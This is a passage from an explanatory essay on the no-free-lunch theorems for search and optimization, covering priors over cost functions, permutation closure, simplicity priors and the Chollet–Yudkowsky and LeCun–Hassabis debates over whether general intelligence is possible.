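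There were exceptions. Training on one of the academic benchmarks improved choices for small drone problems by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 when the costs were rescaled to a common range. Cenikj and colleagues suggest that rescaling removes useful information. Tanaka and colleagues' result suggests another explanation, that the raw scale works as a label for the type of problem. Many search algorithms behave identically if every cost is multiplied by ten, so the scale itself can't make a problem hard for them. Models trained on a mixture of all four sets beat the baseline, but they had seen examples of every kind of problem in the test.

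## Does the analysis rule out a general-purpose optimizer?

People call an optimizer general-purpose when they expect it to find good solutions to many kinds of problems. They can mean that it beats other optimizers on average over all possible problems, that it beats them on the problems that arise in practice, or that it is fast on every class of problems.

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out an optimizer that outperforms others on average across all possible problems, because every black-box search algorithm has the same average there. McDermott likens the theorem to the proof in physics that perpetual motion machines are impossible. The theorem corrected a picture, probably common before, in which a specialized method does best on its own problems while a "robust" one does moderately better than random search on everything. McDermott adapts this picture from a textbook on genetic algorithms.

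Another reason no optimizer can be fast on every class is that some classes are slow even for the best algorithm. Finding a needle among 1,000 candidates takes at least 500.5 evaluations on average, even when the optimizer is given the information that the problem is in the needle class. An optimizer that always had this information could work out the best algorithm for each class and run it. No other optimizer would need fewer evaluations on average, but it would still be slow on the needle class.

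Neither result rules out the claim about real-world problems. The claim may well be false for any particular optimizer, but one has to examine those problems to find out.

### Matching an algorithm to its problems

In Wolpert and Macready's model, the prior $P(f)$ describes the problems the world presents. The chance that algorithm $a$ finds a particular list of costs in $m$ evaluations is then

$$P(d_m^y \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(f)\, P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a).$$

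Each term multiplies the probability of facing $f$ by the chance of getting that list on $f$. The chance of a desired result, such as reaching a cost below some threshold, is the sum of the chances of all the lists in which it occurs.

Take the earlier example with two candidates, A and B, and two costs, 0 and 1. Suppose the four possible problems have these probabilities:

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Probability | Starting at A finds a 0 first | Starting at B finds a 0 first |
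|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A search that starts at A finds a 0 immediately with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and one that starts at B does so with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If all four problems were equally likely, both probabilities would be 0.5.

The calculation multiplies two columns entry by entry and adds the results, giving their inner product. One column contains everything relevant about the algorithm and the other everything relevant about the world. Wolpert and Macready treat each column as an arrow in a space with one dimension per cost function. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every deterministic algorithm's column contains the same number of ones, so all these arrows have the same length and form a cone around the uniform prior, each at the same angle to it. An algorithm does well when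 its arrow points roughly toward the actual prior, and a prior that lies off the cone's axis can be closer to some algorithms' arrows than to others.

This is how Wolpert and Macready reconcile their theorem with the fact that search programs often work. Years of research on the traveling salesman problem have produced algorithms that match the instances researchers care about, even though nobody wrote down the prior $P(f)$. The formula is much less useful for designing algorithms. Wolpert and Macready concede that it is often hard to find even a plausible $P(f)$, and also hard to derive the best algorithm from it.

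Real problems are certainly not uniformly distributed, but Macready and Wolpert warn that this alone doesn't justify any particular algorithm. Someone who knows only that the four problems in the table have unequal probabilities has no reason to start at A, since the imbalance could just as well favor B. Wolpert later proved more generally that all search algorithms also perform equally when averaged over all possible priors.

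McDermott correctly objects that an algorithm can exploit a problem's structure without anyone knowing that structure. Starting at A succeeds 70% of the time even for someone who picked A by tossing a coin. But Wolpert and Macready were writing about what could justify choosing A beforehand, and a coin toss does not justify it.

Many readers took the theorems as advice to assume a uniform prior. In a 2012 working paper, Wolpert replied that "in no sense should they be interpreted as advocating such a distribution". He repeated the point in a 2020 chapter, where he described the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions.

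### How far does the equality extend?

The equality can also hold over a smaller set than all possible cost functions. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any member function's costs among the candidates always gives a function in the set. The sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, which Igel and Toussaint take from earlier work, is that all algorithms perform equally on average over a set, by every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The needle class is closed because shuffling a needle function only moves the needle, but nearly every shuffle of a shifted ring destroys its slope, so the class of shifted rings is not closed.

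Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to unequal probabilities. The equality then holds exactly when any two functions with the same cost histogram are equally likely. A prior can therefore make some histograms, such as those with many good candidates, more likely than others without giving any algorithm an advantage.

Few sets of cost functions are closed under permutation. With four candidates and two costs there are 16 cost functions, which form 65,535 nonempty sets, and only 31 of those are closed. Igel and Toussaint show that the fraction shrinks extremely fast as candidates are added. This is weak evidence about practice because, as McDermott points out, nobody draws their problems at random from all possible sets, and any specific set would be a highly unlikely result of such a draw.

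A better argument uses the neighbors that candidates have in real problems. Two tours, for example, are neighbors if they differ by one swap of cities. Suppose that in some application the cost never jumps from the lowest possible value to the highest between neighbors. Some shuffle of the costs would put those two values on neighboring candidates, so the set of cost functions can't be closed under shuffling. Igel and Toussaint prove the same for a limit on the number of local minima (candidates that are better than all their neighbors).

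McDermott gives an example showing that the traveling salesman problems on six cities are not closed under permutation. In one map of six cities, the shortest tour has length 6 and the longest 32. Swapping two neighboring cities in the shortest tour gives six other tours, each of length 8. Suppose the shortest and longest tours exchange lengths and every other tour keeps its own. Each of the six tours made by swapping shares four of the original tour's six links, and together they use each of those links four times. If the original tour now has length 32 and no distance is negative, the six tours must have a total length of at least 4 × 32 = 128. Their lengths add up to only 48, so no map can produce this set of lengths.

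Escaping the theorem in this way guarantees only that some algorithms differ on some performance measure. It doesn't show which algorithm is better, and the measure may be one that nobody cares about.

### A prior that favors simple functions

Could one general assumption about the world be enough to favor some algorithms, without singling out a particular application? The obvious candidate is simplicity. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied a prior that gives each cost function a probability proportional to

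$$2^{-K(f \mid X, Y)},$$

where $K(f \mid X, Y)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $f$, given the candidates and the possible costs. Every extra bit halves the probability. Up to a constant factor, this is the distribution one gets by feeding coin flips to a universal computer as its program. It therefore suits someone who believes that some unknown computer program generated the problem.

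Everitt and colleagues prove that under this prior some algorithms do better than others once the space of candidates is large enough. Their proof compares two needle functions. If the needle is at the first candidate, a short program of fixed length describes the function. If it is at a candidate with no special description, the program must include the position, which takes about $\log_2 |X|$ bits. The two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition. They also prove that the advantage appears in the number of evaluations needed to find an optimum.

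The advantage is small in one respect, because under this prior every algorithm's expected number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Needle functions are again the cause. Each takes at most about $\log_2 |X|$ bits to describe, so its probability is at least some constant divided by $|X|$. There are $|X|$ of them, so together they make up at least a fixed share $c$ of the prior, however large the space becomes. Since no algorithm can find a randomly placed needle in fewer than $(|X|+1)/2$ evaluations on average, the overall average is at least $c(|X|+1)/2$.

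Everitt and colleagues caution against pessimism, because the constants are probably tiny. In a related bound for computable algorithms, the constant is about $2^{-100}$ for an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe. With a million candidates, that bound is far less than one evaluation, so it rules out nothing in practice. The result does show that simplicity is the wrong property to rely on for search, because even a very simple function may give no clue to where its optimum is.

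Wolpert is not persuaded by attempts to refute no free lunch with a simplicity prior. He argues that the people who make them assume a particular prior and then find that some algorithms suit it, which is what the inner-product formula predicts. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims a refutation, but Everitt and colleagues don't claim one. They argue that their prior is more reasonable than the uniform one, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

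### When can practitioners ignore the theorems?

McDermott argues that researchers can usually ignore the no-free-lunch theorems. McDermott thinks generic methods such as genetic algorithms and hill-climbing are already specialized to the loose collection of problems that people want to solve. Researchers kept the methods that seemed to work and dropped the others, so the remaining methods suit real problems even though nobody defined what those problems have in common.

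One algorithm could therefore beat random search on vehicle routing, scheduling and every other application of a given size. It would lose on shuffled versions of those problems, which nobody wants to solve. McDermott thinks it unlikely that a single algorithm is the best on all real-world problems, but bases this on experience with actual algorithms, not on any theorem. The theorem applies to one fixed set of candidates at a time, and different applications usually have different sets, so it also can't support the common inference that a program that is good at traveling salesman problems must be bad at something else people care about.

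McDermott explains why real problems have exploitable structure by appealing to the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers to exist. Evolution is a kind of search, and it works because a small mutation usually leaves an organism much better off than a random rewrite of all its DNA would. Observers would not have evolved in a universe without such regularities.

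This makes it reasonable to expect some structure, but not necessarily the structure that a particular program needs. A universe can be orderly enough for evolution and still contain many needle problems, such as guessing a password. McDermott accepts that researchers still need evidence to claim that good results on one set of problems will carry over to another.

### The dispute over general intelligence

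The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In a 2017 essay, he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He also argued that every intelligent system we know is specialized, and that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not even learn to move its arms.

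Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main point was that some methods are more general than others in any world with regularities, and that they pay little for it in a world without them. His example is Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails from an unfamiliar coin, the rule gives the next flip a probability of

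$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

of being heads. A predictor that treats all sequences as equally likely stays at 1/2 forever, even after a thousand heads in a row.

If 1,000 flips split evenly between heads and tails, Laplace's rule gives the whole sequence about 25 times less probability than the uniform predictor does. If they all come up heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/1001, while the uniform predictor gives it $2^{-1000}$. The loss in the first case is trivial next to the gain in the second, unless one thinks that patterned sequences are no more likely than any others.

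Few people think the analysis rules out a general-purpose optimizer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that under a uniform prior, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Yudkowsky ranks predictors by the range of worlds they cope with. Laplace's rule copes with more worlds than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, and a person copes with still more, because people notice patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails. As for the octopus, people learned to drive cars and fly airplanes, neither of which existed when human brains evolved.

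Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument from the theorem, but his example is about prediction, and search can be hard even when prediction is easy. On a needle function with one good candidate among 1,000, always predicting a miss is right 999 times out of 1,000, but finding the needle still takes about 500 evaluations on average.

Chollet later put the theorem to a more modest use. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he takes the theorem's central message to be that "to learn from data, one must make assumptions about it". Yudkowsky could agree with that. Chollet then proposes testing AI systems in a way that controls for the knowledge they start with and takes human intelligence as the frame of reference.

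The argument resumed in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general to us. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialize to some degree, but he argued that brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are approximately Turing machines, and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

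LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that even if brains are Turing machines in principle, real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also use the no free lunch theorems to reject definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover everything computable. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, they argue, has almost none for each.

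Macready and Wolpert have a stronger case than Hassabis on finite systems. We can infer little about what a system can do with limited resources from what it could learn with unlimited ones. The equivalent claim about search, that an algorithm can find the optimum given unlimited evaluations, is trivial, because any algorithm that never repeats a candidate finds it within $|X|$ evaluations.

Their energy argument, however, is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, which ignores energy and computing time and would hold for an algorithm with unlimited amounts of both. The theorem's average also weights all tasks equally, which a definition that covers all computable tasks doesn't have to do. And if tasks share structure, one method can serve many of them, so the energy spent on it isn't divided among them. Whether real tasks share enough structure is an empirical question, and Hassabis himself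 says that a finite system has to specialize to whatever it is learning from. The two sides disagree mainly about how wide a range of tasks one system can cover and whether to call that range general.

### Searchers that read the problem first

Language models, like people, don't search in the way the theorem assumes. A model given a traveling salesman problem can read the table of distances, and its training text described methods for solving such problems. In the inner-product formula's terms, training supplies something like a prior, and the problem's description narrows the class before the first evaluation. Such a system's success therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. If someone removed the description, gave the candidates arbitrary labels and shuffled the costs among them at random, the same system would on average do no better than random search.

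Wolpert considered a similar approach, recording how search algorithms perform on real problems and training a learning program on the results. This helps only if new problems resemble the old ones. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms, and Smith's have usually done better. The possible universes consistent with that record include as many where Smith's lead disappears as where it continues. Nobody would bet on Jones for that reason, but betting on Smith requires an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the record. That assumption sometimes fails in practice, as it did for the trained algorithm selectors that mostly transferred poorly between kinds of problem.

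Knowledge also can't remove the need for evaluations when it doesn't determine the answer. Everitt and colleagues mention drug design, where each evaluation is an expensive experiment on a mix of chemicals. A system that draws on the entire chemistry literature may rule out nearly every mixture before the first experiment. But if finding the right one among the remaining 1,000 is a needle problem, the system will still need about 500 experiments on average.
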